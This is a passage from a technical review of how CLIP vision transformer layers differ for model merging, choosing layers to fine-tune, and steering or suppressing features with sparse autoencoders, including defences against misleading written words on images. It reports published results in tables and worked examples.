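Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence*, measured how well the tasks separate at each layer. Residuals aren't directly comparable between layers, because activations can be much longer in one layer than in another. They therefore divided each residual by the length of the activation, and compared the correct task i with its closest rival:

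margin = minⱼ≠ᵢ (rⱼ / ‖z‖) − rᵢ / ‖z‖.

In the earlier example, z = (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so the residuals of 4 and 3 become 0.8 and 0.6. The router is right if the image belongs to task B, with a margin of 0.2, and wrong if it belongs to task A, with a margin of −0.2.

They averaged this margin over 32 training images for each task. In ViT-B/32 with eight tasks, the margins in the early blocks were negative or close to zero for the attention layers and even lower for the MLP layers. In blocks 6 to 11 (counted from 0), the MLP layers had clearly positive margins, larger than those of the attention layers in the same blocks. Separation therefore appears in the second half of this encoder. In ViT-L/14 with 20 tasks, the average margin of the MLP layers was also negative at first and generally rose towards the end.

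The negative margins at early layers are compatible with those layers carrying no usable evidence about the task, as far as this method can detect, and don't mean that the layers are misleading. The correct task has to beat the best of its rivals, so with eight tasks and no useful information, it would win for only one image in eight, and the average margin would be below zero.

Li and colleagues suggest that MLP layers in the second half are better for routing because their input already includes what attention has added in the same block.

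The best layer again depended on the task. With 20 tasks, car images had large margins in the last MLP layers of both ViT-B encoders, whereas EMNIST had smaller margins there. This may be partly because no other task in the collection involves telling cars apart, while EMNIST has to be separated from MNIST, which contains the same digits. Adding a task to the collection can therefore change another task's margin, even if the layer and its features stay the same.

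### Combining evidence from five layers

Because different layers suit different tasks, Li and colleagues developed MATE (multi-layer aggregated routing evidence). It calculates task weights at the five MLP layers with the largest average margins, then averages them across the layers. It uses these averages again at the end, multiplying each task classifier's scores by its task's average weight.

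MATE was more accurate than MASS in all nine combinations of encoder and number of tasks, by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. On ViT-B/32 with eight tasks, it reached 88.9%, compared with 87.1% for MASS and 90.3% for separately fine-tuned models. It also identified the task correctly in 98.7% of cases, compared with 97.3% for MASS. With 20 tasks, the figures were 86.3% and 84.1%.

Some of the improvement comes from weighting the classifiers' scores and has little to do with layers. When the router kept several tasks for a satellite image, including the correct one, it ranked the correct task first 90.1% of the time, but that task's classifier had the highest score only 60.4% of the time. The classifiers had never been compared with one another in training, so one for the wrong task could easily score higher. Multiplying the scores by the task weights, which use evidence from inside the network,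 raised the 60.4% to 89.4%.

The table shows what the extra layers add by comparing the average accuracy, in percent, of versions that all weight the classifiers in this way. The column for random layers gives the mean of three draws.

| Encoder | Tasks | MASS as published | One layer, weighted classifiers | Five selected layers (MATE) | Five random layers | All MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
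| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 87.08 | 88.52 | 88.91 | 86.86 | 87.22 |
| ViT-B/32 | 14 | 82.90 | 83.77 | 85.09 | 83.40 | 84.55 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 81.17 | 81.43 | 82.25 | 78.59 | 80.89 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 90.60 | 91.31 | 91.44 | 90.78 | 91.05 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 | 87.83 | 88.17 | 88.55 | 86.14 | 88.54 |
| ViT-B/16 | 20 | 81.11 | 80.95 | 82.95 | 79.99 | 81.36 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 92.97 | 93.55 | 93.66 | 93.77 | 93.80 |
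| ViT-L/14 | 14 | 90.95 | 91.39 | 91.58 | 92.21 | 92.45 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 90.84 | 90.55 | 91.00 | 91.29 | 90.53 |

Using five layers instead of one adds between 0.1 and 2.0 points. In the two smaller encoders, the selected layers also beat the random ones every time, by up to 3.7 points, so the margins do help to find useful layers here.

### Random layers do as well in the larger model

On ViT-L/14, the five random layers did better on average than the five selected ones in all three settings. The differences are small, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 points, and the last is well within the variation between draws. But if the layers with the largest margins were the best ones to use, the selected layers should have done better. With 8 and 14 tasks, using every MLP layer, including the early ones with negative average margins, also did better than using the selected five.

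The particular images sampled are unlikely to be the cause. Li and colleagues repeated the layer selection 135 times across the nine settings, with 8, 16 or 32 images per task, and got the same layers in all but one run.

The choice of layers may matter less in the larger model. With eight tasks, a fixed merged ViT-L/14 is already within about three points of separately fine-tuned models, while the gap for ViT-B/32 is about seven points, so better routing can improve the larger model less. This explains why the differences are small, but not why random layers perform better.

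Redundancy could explain that. In ViT-L/14, the average margin generally rises with depth, at least with 20 tasks, so the five highest-scoring layers are probably close together near the end. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and may make the same mistakes. Five random layers are more spread out, so their errors may cancel more often. Comparing sets of layers with similar margins but different spacing could test this.

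A higher average margin also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Suppose one layer has margins of 0.30 for cars and −0.02 for digits, and another has 0.05 for both. The first has the higher average, 0.14 against 0.05, but it would send a typical digit to the wrong task, while the second would route typical images from both tasks correctly. The router picks the task with the smallest residual, so a large margin for cars doesn't compensate for an error on digits.

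The single-layer results suggest that this matters in practice. In six of the nine settings, routing from the layer with the highest average margin did worse than routing from the layer MASS used, and in another it did equally well. On ViT-B/16 with 14 tasks, it scored 83.97%, compared with 88.17% for the MASS layer. Anyone choosing a routing layer should therefore measure how often it identifies the correct task, separately for each task, as well as the size of the margins. Combinations of layers should be tested too, since layers that do well individually may add little to one another.

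## Fine-tuning: which layers to change for a new domain

The updates that different tasks make to CLIP overlap most in the first blocks. This fits the common advice to adapt CLIP to a new kind of image by changing the late layers and leaving the early ones alone. For example, *From Phase Grounding to Intelligent Surgical Narratives* (2026) adapted a ViT-B/32 to surgical videos by training only the last three layers of each encoder.

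The usual argument for leaving early layers unchanged is that they hold generic features, such as edges and colours, which a new task can use as they are. Changing these layers would therefore bring little benefit, and it may damage what the model already does well because every later layer depends on them. Neuron labels support the claim that early features are generic, but the claims about benefit and damage need to be tested with fine-tuning experiments.

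### Adapters in the upper blocks

In *MMA*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which layers are generic before deciding where to intervene. At each layer of three CLIP models, they trained a linear probe to identify which of 11 datasets an image came from. The datasets included cars, flowers, textures and satellite photographs. The probes were more accurate at higher layers. Yang and colleagues concluded that higher layers hold knowledge specific to each dataset, while lower layers hold knowledge that generalises across them.

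This measure counts a feature as general if it doesn't distinguish between datasets, but such a feature may not be useful for any of them. A layer that produced the same vector for every image would count as perfectly general. The probes are therefore evidence that late layers hold dataset-specific information, but they don't show that early layers need no changes.

Yang and colleagues then built the Multi-Modal Adapter (MMA). An adapter is a small trainable network attached to a frozen model. From block k onwards, each block of the image encoder computes

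output = V(z) + α · W_up δ(W_shared δ(W_down z)),

where V is the frozen block, z is its input and δ is a nonlinear function. W_down compresses each token to 32 numbers and W_up expands the result again. The text encoder has similar adapters, and W_shared is the same matrix in both encoders, so training on images also affects the text side. The factor α is only 0.001, which keeps the changes small.

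The adapters were trained on some of the classes in each dataset, using 16 images per class, and tested on both those classes and the ones left out of training. With adapters in blocks 5 to 12, counted from 1, accuracy averaged 83.20% on the seen classes and 76.80% on the unseen ones. The original CLIP scored 69.34% and 74.22%.

Moving the first adapter from the embedding layer up to block 5 considerably raised accuracy on unseen classes and left accuracy on seen classes roughly the same. Starting at block 5 gave the best balance, measured by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. When the adapters instead started at the embedding layer and ended at a chosen block, including more blocks generally raised accuracy on seen classes and lowered it on unseen ones.

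"Higher layers" here means two thirds of the encoder, including all the middle blocks. For tests that trained on ImageNet and then moved to other datasets, Yang and colleagues used only blocks 9 to 12. The best range also depends on how the blocks change, as a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning of both encoders shows:

| Trained part | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
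| None (original CLIP) | 69.34% | 74.22% | 71.70% |
| Block 12 | 80.77% | 74.08% | 77.28% |
| Blocks 10–12 | 83.02% | 74.55% | 78.56% |
| Blocks 8–12 | 83.77% | 73.77% | 78.45% |
| Blocks 5–12 | 83.21% | 70.95% | 76.59% |
| Adapters in blocks 5–12 | 83.20% | 76.80% | 79.87% |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked best on the last three blocks. Extending it down to block 5 reduced accuracy on unseen classes to three points below the original CLIP's, whereas adapters in the same blocks raised that accuracy. Making the change larger by increasing α tenfold, to 0.01, raised accuracy on seen classes to 84.27% but lowered it on unseen classes to 74.32%.

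These results are weaker evidence about the image encoder than they seem, because the depth tests changed both encoders together. Accuracy on unseen classes was 74.18% with adapters in the image encoder alone, almost the same as with no adapters, and 75.81% with adapters in the text encoder alone. The improvement on unseen classes depends heavily on the adapters in the text encoder.

Other work with adapters also favours late layers, though a different number of them. In *Graph-guided Cross-composition Feature Disentanglement for Compositional Zero-shot Learning*, Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) adapted CLIP to recognise new combinations of familiar attributes and objects, such as a green tomato after training on red tomatoes and green apples. They added adapters from the top block downwards. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different states, adapting the last three blocks gave the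 best results. Geng, Zhu and colleagues suggest that adapters in the last six overfit the training data. They didn't test adapters in early blocks alone.

Tong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Adapter Naturally Serves as Decoupler for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation*, compared shallow and deep positions for an adapter, but in a ResNet-50. They measured how similar the network's features were between the training images and images from each of four other datasets. An adapter in the deeper layers increased this similarity in the module after the ResNet for all four datasets, while an adapter in the shallower layers increased it for only one.

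### Shrinking the early updates

Instead of choosing a block at which changes begin, Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, let the changes grow gradually with depth. Their method edits a model after ordinary fine-tuning. It multiplies the task vector at block l of L by

λ_l = α + β (l − 1)/(L − 1),

and adds the result back to the pretrained weights. Here α is the factor for the first block and α + β is the factor for the last. To reduce forgetting in a single model, Wang and colleagues set β = 1 − α, so that the last block keeps its full update.

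For a 12-block encoder with α = 0.12, the factor rises by 0.08 per block:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

If fine-tuning raised one weight in each block by 0.05, the edited model would keep an increase of 0.006 in block 1, 0.026 in block 6 and 0.05 in block 12.

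Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 separately on eight tasks and tested each model on its own task and on the other seven. They also compared LiNeS with methods that restrict the early layers during training:

| Method | Own task | Other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.5% | 38.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then LiNeS | 90.3% | 48.0% |
| Learning rate rising linearly with depth | 90.7% | 46.9% |
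| First half of the blocks frozen | 90.4% | 46.8% |
| Only the last block trained | 85.6% | 46.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other tasks by about 10 points. LiNeS, which shrinks the updates to early layers more than those to deep layers, recovered nearly all of that loss and gave up only 0.2 points on the task the model was fine-tuned on. Shrinking any update should reduce forgetting somewhat, so Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, shrinking the deep updates and keeping the early ones. This significantly lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned task and restored less accuracy on the others. In these experiments, the early updates therefore contributed little to the fine-tuned task and caused much of the forgetting.

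Freezing the first half of the blocks is almost as good, and simpler. Training only the last block scores about five points lower on the new task and doesn't preserve the other tasks any better, so changing late layers can cause forgetting too.

LiNeS also needs some information about what to preserve. Wang and colleagues chose α using validation images from both the new task and the other tasks, with twice the weight on the new task. Someone who doesn't know which abilities will matter later can't tune α this way.

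The same scaling reduces interference when merging models. For a sum of eight task vectors in ViT-B/32, Wang and colleagues set α to 1/8 and tuned β to 0.3, so the factors rise with depth from 0.125 to 0.425. Average accuracy increased from 69.7% with the best uniform factor to 74.2%. With 20 tasks, it increased from 60.3% to 63.4% in ViT-B/32 and from 74.0% to 77.1% in ViT-L/14. TSV-Merge, which adjusts the directions of the updates, reached 85.9% on ViT-B/32 with eight tasks, so depth scaling probably removes only part of the interference.

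Two other merging methods learn each layer's factor from data, without assuming that early layers are generic. Wang and colleagues found that the learned factors were close to those of LiNeS. The exact shape of the increase matters less. A quadratic curve did slightly better than a straight line with 20 tasks and slightly worse with eight.

The rule doesn't hold for every transformer. T5, a language model, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that produces the answer. Shrinking the updates to the decoder's early layers preserved accuracy on the new task, but doing the same in the encoder reduced it. Wang and colleagues therefore applied LiNeS only to the decoder.

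### When early layers are the ones to change

Features that work across ordinary photographs may still fail on images that differ at the pixel level. For example, an edge detector that works for both cars and birds can respond all over a noisy picture. The later layers might still recognise the object if the early layers passed on the right edges.

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of tuning different parts of a network, one at a time, with the rest frozen. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, tuning only the first block of a ResNet-26 worked best, reaching 82.8% accuracy compared with 79.9% for tuning everything. Tuning middle blocks worked best when the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of members, such as different vegetables. Tuning the last layer worked best when the link between features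 and labels changed.

They explain this with a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the last, and φ sets negative values to zero. Suppose a corruption turns each input x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. If the correct outputs are instead multiplied by t, replacing v with tv produces the new outputs.

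Suppose each input contains a red value and a blue value, the correct answer is the red value, and the first layer reads only the red channel. If a faulty camera swaps the channels, fine-tuning the first layer can fix the error by making it read the blue channel. Fine-tuning only the last layer can't help, because the frozen first layer still discards the blue channel, which now holds the correct answer.

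Changing every layer could also fix the camera problem, but with few examples it may damage parts that still work. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified linear network. In an extreme case, they adapted a ResNet, without labels, to a stream of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Average accuracy was 46.5% with no adaptation, 49.0% when they adapted only the first block, and 1.8% when they adapted every layer.

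Their tests with CLIP give more mixed support for changing early layers. They first trained a ViT-B/16 on many images from one domain, then adapted it to another with about 100 labelled images or fewer. One task used tissue images from a new hospital, where lighting and equipment may differ. The other used satellite photographs of buildings and land in Africa, after training on photographs from five regions of the world. The table gives accuracy in percent with two training algorithms, SGD and AdamW:

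| Tuned part | Tissue, SGD | Tissue, AdamW | Satellite, SGD | Satellite, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
| Everything | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 |

Tuning the embedding layer worked best for tissue images, and tuning the last three blocks worked best for satellite images, regardless of the algorithm used. With AdamW, however, the embedding layer's advantage over tuning the whole model shrank from 3.3 points to 0.5. Tuning the first three blocks with AdamW was worse than no tuning on both tasks. The evidence for changing early parts of CLIP therefore mostly supports changing the embedding layer, which turns pixels into tokens before the first block.

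The best layers to tune are not always at the start or end of the network. On Living-17, where the test images show new kinds of animals within familiar classes, tuning a middle part of CLIP gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for tuning everything.

These results don't contradict LiNeS. Lee and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on the new domain but didn't test whether it kept its other abilities. Wang and colleagues tested both, on tasks whose images were mostly free of deliberate corruption. Changing early layers could be the best way to adapt a model to a new microscope and still make it worse at ordinary photographs.

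### Choosing layers for a current CLIP model

*Uniformity First* (2025) tested a CLIP ViT-B/16 on 15 types of corrupted ImageNet photographs and showed that corruption remains a problem for CLIP. Lee and colleagues ran their corruption tests on ResNets, so their results don't show whether early layers are also the best to tune for corrupted images in CLIP.

Recent probing results suggest that late layers may need to change too. According to *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), probes on the final layers of a frozen ViT become less accurate as images differ more from its training data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that after fine-tuning a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k, accuracy instead rose steadily towards the last layers, even for images with speckle noise. But the fine-tuning also changed earlier layers, so the improvement in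 the late layers may have started with better features from earlier blocks.

Looking at the gradients is one way to choose layers without much compute. Lee and colleagues divided the size of each weight tensor's gradient by the size of its weights, and gave tensors with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. In their ResNets, this matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but usually did worse than trying every block and keeping the best. The gradients come only from the new task, so this method doesn't account for how a change would affect old ones.

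Another option is to restrict which features change, whichever layers cause the change. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet alters CLIP's final image representation. After fine-tuning, the representation's similarity to the original was 0.40, where 1 means the same geometry, and only 19% of the original sparse autoencoder features remained.

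They then added a penalty for activating features that the original model did not use for the same image. The fine-tuned model can still strengthen or weaken the features that the original did use. To tell a fire truck from a pickup, for instance, it can give more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint". The resulting models matched or exceeded the best earlier methods on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it. The penalty applies only to the final representation, so every block can still change, including the early ones.

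## Steering and suppressing features with sparse autoencoders

Steering edits a model's activations at a chosen layer while the model processes an image, for example by strengthening a feature for dragons or removing one for blonde hair. It leaves the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them for every image. Steering works best with units that each represent one concept. CLIP's own neurons often mix several concepts, so researchers usually steer with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

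In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream after each of the 12 blocks of a CLIP ViT-B/32, numbered 0 to 11, and compared steering at every depth.

### How an SAE learns features and how to edit one

An SAE rewrites a token's vector x as a sum of features:

x = Σ fⱼ nⱼ + b + ε.

Here fⱼ is the activation of feature j, nⱼ is the feature's direction (a vector of length 1), b is a constant offset, and ε is the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. A token in ViT-B/32 has 768 numbers, and the dictionary of Joseph and colleagues has 49,152 features. To train the SAE, they ran images through the frozen CLIP model, collected the vectors at one layer, and minimised

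loss = ‖ε‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activations, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from few features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a larger reconstruction error. Top-k SAEs drop the activation penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

Steering replaces the activation fⱼ with a chosen value s and passes the edited vector to the next block:

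x′ = x + (s − fⱼ) nⱼ.

A large s amplifies the feature, and s = 0 suppresses it. If a "blonde" feature has an activation of 4 in some token, suppressing it subtracts 4 times the blonde direction and leaves the rest of the vector, including ε, unchanged.

The number of active features depends on the token and the layer. Patch tokens had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 for tokens in GPT-2, a language model. The class token had few in the early layers and many more from around layers 6 and 7, probably because it contains little information about the image until attention brings some in from the patches. The counts depend on λ, so the comparison with GPT-2 is rough.

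### Measuring steerability

To measure what a feature does to the output, Joseph and colleagues set it to a strength s in every token and had CLIP assign probabilities to 5,000 words, as it does to class names in zero-shot classification. The steerability of feature f is the squared change in these probabilities, summed over the words v and averaged over the images:

S_f = average over images of Σᵥ (P̃(v) − P(v))²,

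where P and P̃ are the probabilities before and after steering.

With 5,000 words, each word's probability is usually close to zero before steering. If steering moves all the probability to "dragon", the score is about 1. If it spreads the probability equally over four words, the score is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and with twenty words it is 0.05. Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which roughly means that steering it concentrates the probability on fewer than ten words.

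At layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 tested features were steerable, and about 100 of those moved all the probability to one word. Together, the tested features could strongly promote about 550 of the 5,000 words (11%), compared with about 50 words (1%) for an equal share of the layer's ordinary neurons.

Most of this advantage comes from the size of the dictionary. A quarter of the neurons is 192 units, while a quarter of the features is about 12,000, so the neurons tested reached more words per unit than the features did. The proportion of steerable units was similar for neurons and features. An SAE is still more useful for steering towards a particular concept, because it offers more directions to choose from.

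Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the score also ignores whether the promoted words are related. A feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" scores as well as one that promotes two synonyms.

### Three misleading cues

For a more practical test, Joseph and colleagues tried to remove cues that lead CLIP to wrong answers. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify faces as male or female, and the misleading cue was blonde hair. In Waterbirds, it was the land or water behind the bird. They used the same procedure at each layer:

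1. Split the training images into those with the cue and those without it.
2. Select every feature whose average activation is higher with the cue by at least a threshold τ.
3. Set these features to zero and measure accuracy on validation images, for many values of τ.
4. Keep the best τ and test it on new images.

They chose τ by two rules. Under the strict rule, they sought the best combination of overall and worst-group accuracy. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritized the worst group and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for the best SAE at each layer.

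| Layer (from 0) | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 77.78 | 77.78 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| 0 | 79.44 | 81.67 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| 1 | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.43 | 30.84 |
| 2 | 79.44 | 82.78 | **24.61** | 24.61 |
| 3 | 78.89 | 83.33 | 24.14 | 33.96 |
| 4 | 80.00 | 80.56 | 23.21 | 27.73 |
| 5 | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.74 | **36.60** |
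| 6 | 80.00 | 81.11 | 22.43 | 33.18 |
| 7 | **81.11** | 84.44 | 22.43 | 28.66 |
| 8 | **81.11** | 85.56 | 22.43 | 24.92 |
| 9 | 79.44 | **86.67** | 22.74 | 22.74 |
| 10 | 80.00 | 83.89 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| 11 | 80.56 | 83.33 | 22.43 | 23.83 |

The best layer appears to depend on the cue. For CelebA it was 7 or 8 under the strict rule and 9 under the relaxed one, while for Waterbirds it was 2 or 5. Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that middle layers work best is therefore only partly true, though the best layer was not the first or the last in either task.

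The strict results are weak evidence about which layers work best. The CelebA percentages fit a worst group of 180 images, so the improvement from 77.78% to 81.11% is six images, and layer 11 is one image behind the best layers. The largest strict improvement on Waterbirds is about 14 images out of 642. The relaxed results show larger differences and a clearer pattern. On Waterbirds, most of the improvement came at layers 3 to 6 and had disappeared by layer 9, while on CelebA the best results came at layers 7 to 9.

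Controls suggest that the selected features matter. Suppressing random SAE features never raised worst-group accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Suppressing ordinary neurons, chosen in the same way as the features, raised it by up to 2.8 points on CelebA but did not raise it on Waterbirds.

Results also varied with the choice of SAE. At layer 5 on Waterbirds, three SAEs gave 36.60%, 25.55% and 22.43% under the relaxed rule. Taking the best SAE at every layer therefore somewhat overstates the results a user could expect, and it may favour layers where one SAE happened to do well. Even in the best result, CLIP misclassified most of the worst group. The 14-point gain is close to the 12 points that Gandelsman and colleagues gained by removing location heads from a ViT-B/16, but it started from a much lower baseline.

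The third cue was a misleading word written on the picture, such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else. Joseph and colleagues suppressed 495 features at the last layer and compared the result with Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token for the text encoder and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The table gives percentage accuracy on three datasets of such pictures.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
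|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE features suppressed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Suppressing the features lowered the score on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 points. The experiment covered only the last layer for this cue, so it provides no evidence that middle layers are better.

### Why the most steerable layer may be a poor place to remove a cue

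Layer 11 has many steerable features, but suppressing features there had almost no effect on Waterbirds. Steerability measures how cleanly a feature can add a word to the output, while suppression needs features that contain the unwanted cue and little else.

The last layer has an advantage in the steerability test. After layer 11, the class token passes through only the normalisation and the projection before the output. If the steering strength s is large enough, the feature's direction outweighs everything else in the token, and the image hardly matters. The score then mostly measures how well that direction matches a word in the joint image-text space. This fits the observation that strengths above 150 produced no further change. A background feature with no good match among the 5,000 words would get a low score, even if removing it helped.

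Removing a cue late may also leave its effects in place. Suppose block 8 reads "blonde" from the residual stream and adds "woman". Suppressing "blonde" after block 7 prevents this, but suppressing it after block 9 leaves "woman" in the residual stream. Very early in the model, the information may still be spread over many simple features, so if only some are removed, later blocks could rebuild the cue from the rest.

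Joseph and colleagues hypothesise that diffuse features, such as land and water backgrounds, are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with other features, while localised ones, such as blonde hair, are easier to separate later. The results fit this hypothesis but can't test it, because they cover only two cues, from datasets that differ in much more than cue size. A proper test would use many cues of different sizes on the same images.

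### Blocking written words where they enter

Written words are a useful case because information about them reaches the class token at a fairly clear point. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote a wrong class name on each photograph and trained linear probes on the class token at every layer, one set to identify the object and another to identify the written word. Object accuracy rose gradually. Word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the last layer of every model.

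Attention steps raised the accuracy of both kinds of probe, while MLP steps tended to lower it. Hufe and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that concentrate on the part of the image containing text. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the model, and probe accuracy for words began to climb rapidly only after those heads. They then stopped up to a tenth of the model's heads from writing to the class token. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with misleading words by 17 to 22 points in five encoders and lowered accuracy on the clean images by less than one point.

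Changing how much these heads attended to the patches also made the attack stronger or weaker, so the heads do transmit the words. But blocking them leaves the text in the patch tokens, and a language model that takes those tokens as input could still be misled.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, combined the two approaches. They trained a separate sparse dictionary for each attention head in the last fifth of the blocks and used the features to find heads that respond mainly to text. Blocking these heads raised average accuracy across five encoders from 45.6% to 82.4% on the pictures from Materzyńska and colleagues, compared with 63.7% for *Dyslexify*. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by one point. Blocking a head only when its output was unusually large reduced that loss to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the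 Materzyńska pictures was then 76.8%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that SAE steering without this kind of tracing performs at best about as well as Defense-Prefix. They did not test Joseph and colleagues' method, which edits only the last layer, after the heads have already copied the words. Suppressing SAE features at each layer from the middle onwards would be a fairer comparison.

### Do features match single concepts better at greater depth?

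Removing a feature is safer if it responds to only one thing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measured how close each feature comes to this with a monosemanticity score. They used a second image encoder, usually DINOv2, to measure the similarity of each pair of images. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of the feature's activations on the two images.

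Suppose a feature has activations of 1, 1 and 0.1 on two parrots and a truck. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the truck. The weights for the three pairs are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is (0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 1.2 = 0.77. If the feature responded equally to all three images, the score would be 0.37. In 1,000 comparisons between two features, people agreed with the score 79% of the time on which feature had the more consistent images.

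The SAEs were trained on the class token at several depths of a CLIP ViT-L, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 23. The table gives scores for one type of SAE, which has 4,096 features, or 3,072 when trained on the output of the final projection.

| Layer | Average feature | Best feature |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 17 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 22 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 23 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| After the final projection | 0.23 | 0.89 |

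The average consistency of features rose more than fourfold between layers 11 and 22, then levelled off. The best features at layer 11 were about as consistent as the best at any later layer. Someone who needs one clean feature may therefore find it at layer 11, halfway through the network, although most features there are less consistent.

The measure probably explains part of the rise. A feature for green could respond to a lawn, a lime and a bus. It would score low because the images have little else in common, even though it represents a single concept. Features for written words would also score low, and Liu and colleagues used low image similarity as a sign that a head reads text. Early layers contain more features for colours and textures, so a low average there doesn't necessarily mean that their features mix concepts.

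The rise also came later in SigLIP, another CLIP-style model. When similarity was measured using CLIP's ViT-B, SigLIP's average scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 from layer 11 to layer 21, then reached 0.62 at the end. CLIP's ViT-L had already reached 0.57 by layer 17 on the same scale.

Pach and colleagues also steered the language model LLaVA by editing features at layer 22 of CLIP. When given a blank white image and asked for a love poem, LLaVA wrote more and more about pencils as they strengthened a "pencil" feature. In a test of 1,000 features on the white image, steering raised the similarity between LLaVA's one-word answer and the images that activate the feature from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, correct pairs of images and class names average 0.283, and random pairs average 0.185. They chose layer 22 because LLaVA takes its image input from that layer, so the test doesn't compare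 depths.

### Local and whole-image features

Two features called "dog" can have different roles if one responds to a patch of fur and the other to a dog anywhere in the picture. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this difference information scope. They measured it by taking two crops of an image, shifted by one patch, and comparing where a feature is active in the area the crops share. A local feature should stay on the same content, while a feature that depends on the wider context may jump to another patch.

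The contextual dependency score measures how far the activation has to move to turn one map into the other, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. In ViT-B/16, the shared area is 13 × 13 patches, so if all of a feature's activity moves by three patches, the score is 3 / (13√2), or 0.16. Ro and colleagues set the threshold at 0.14 for this model, which put 17,329 features in the local group and 7,247 in the context-dependent group.

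They then removed each group from the patch tokens of the final layer and trained linear probes on what was left. Segmentation labels every pixel, and its score, mIoU, measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap.

| Encoder | Removed features | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 74.82% | 25.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | Context-dependent | 75.54% | 26.02 |
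| ViT-B/16 | Local | 64.86% | 11.65 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 80.82% | 26.66 |
| ViT-L/14 | Context-dependent | 81.28% | 26.44 |
| ViT-L/14 | Local | 78.30% | 13.89 |

Removing local features roughly halved the segmentation score in both models but hurt classification much less in the larger model than in the smaller one. In a ViT-L that takes larger images, removing these features improved classification from 80.69% to 82.89%. Removing context-dependent features did little harm to either task.

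The score measures whether a feature stays in place, so an unreliable feature could get the same score as one that summarises the image. Independent evidence supports the view that context-dependent features summarise the image, since they are most active on a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors, which earlier research had linked to whole-image information. The distinction between local and context-dependent features affects which tokens to edit when steering. Suppressing a local feature in the patches that show an object could remove that object, but a context-dependent feature may be active in an unrelated patch of sky. Ro and colleagues studied only the final layer of CLIP, so their results don't show at what depth the two groups separate.

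### Reconstruction error and the choice of dictionary

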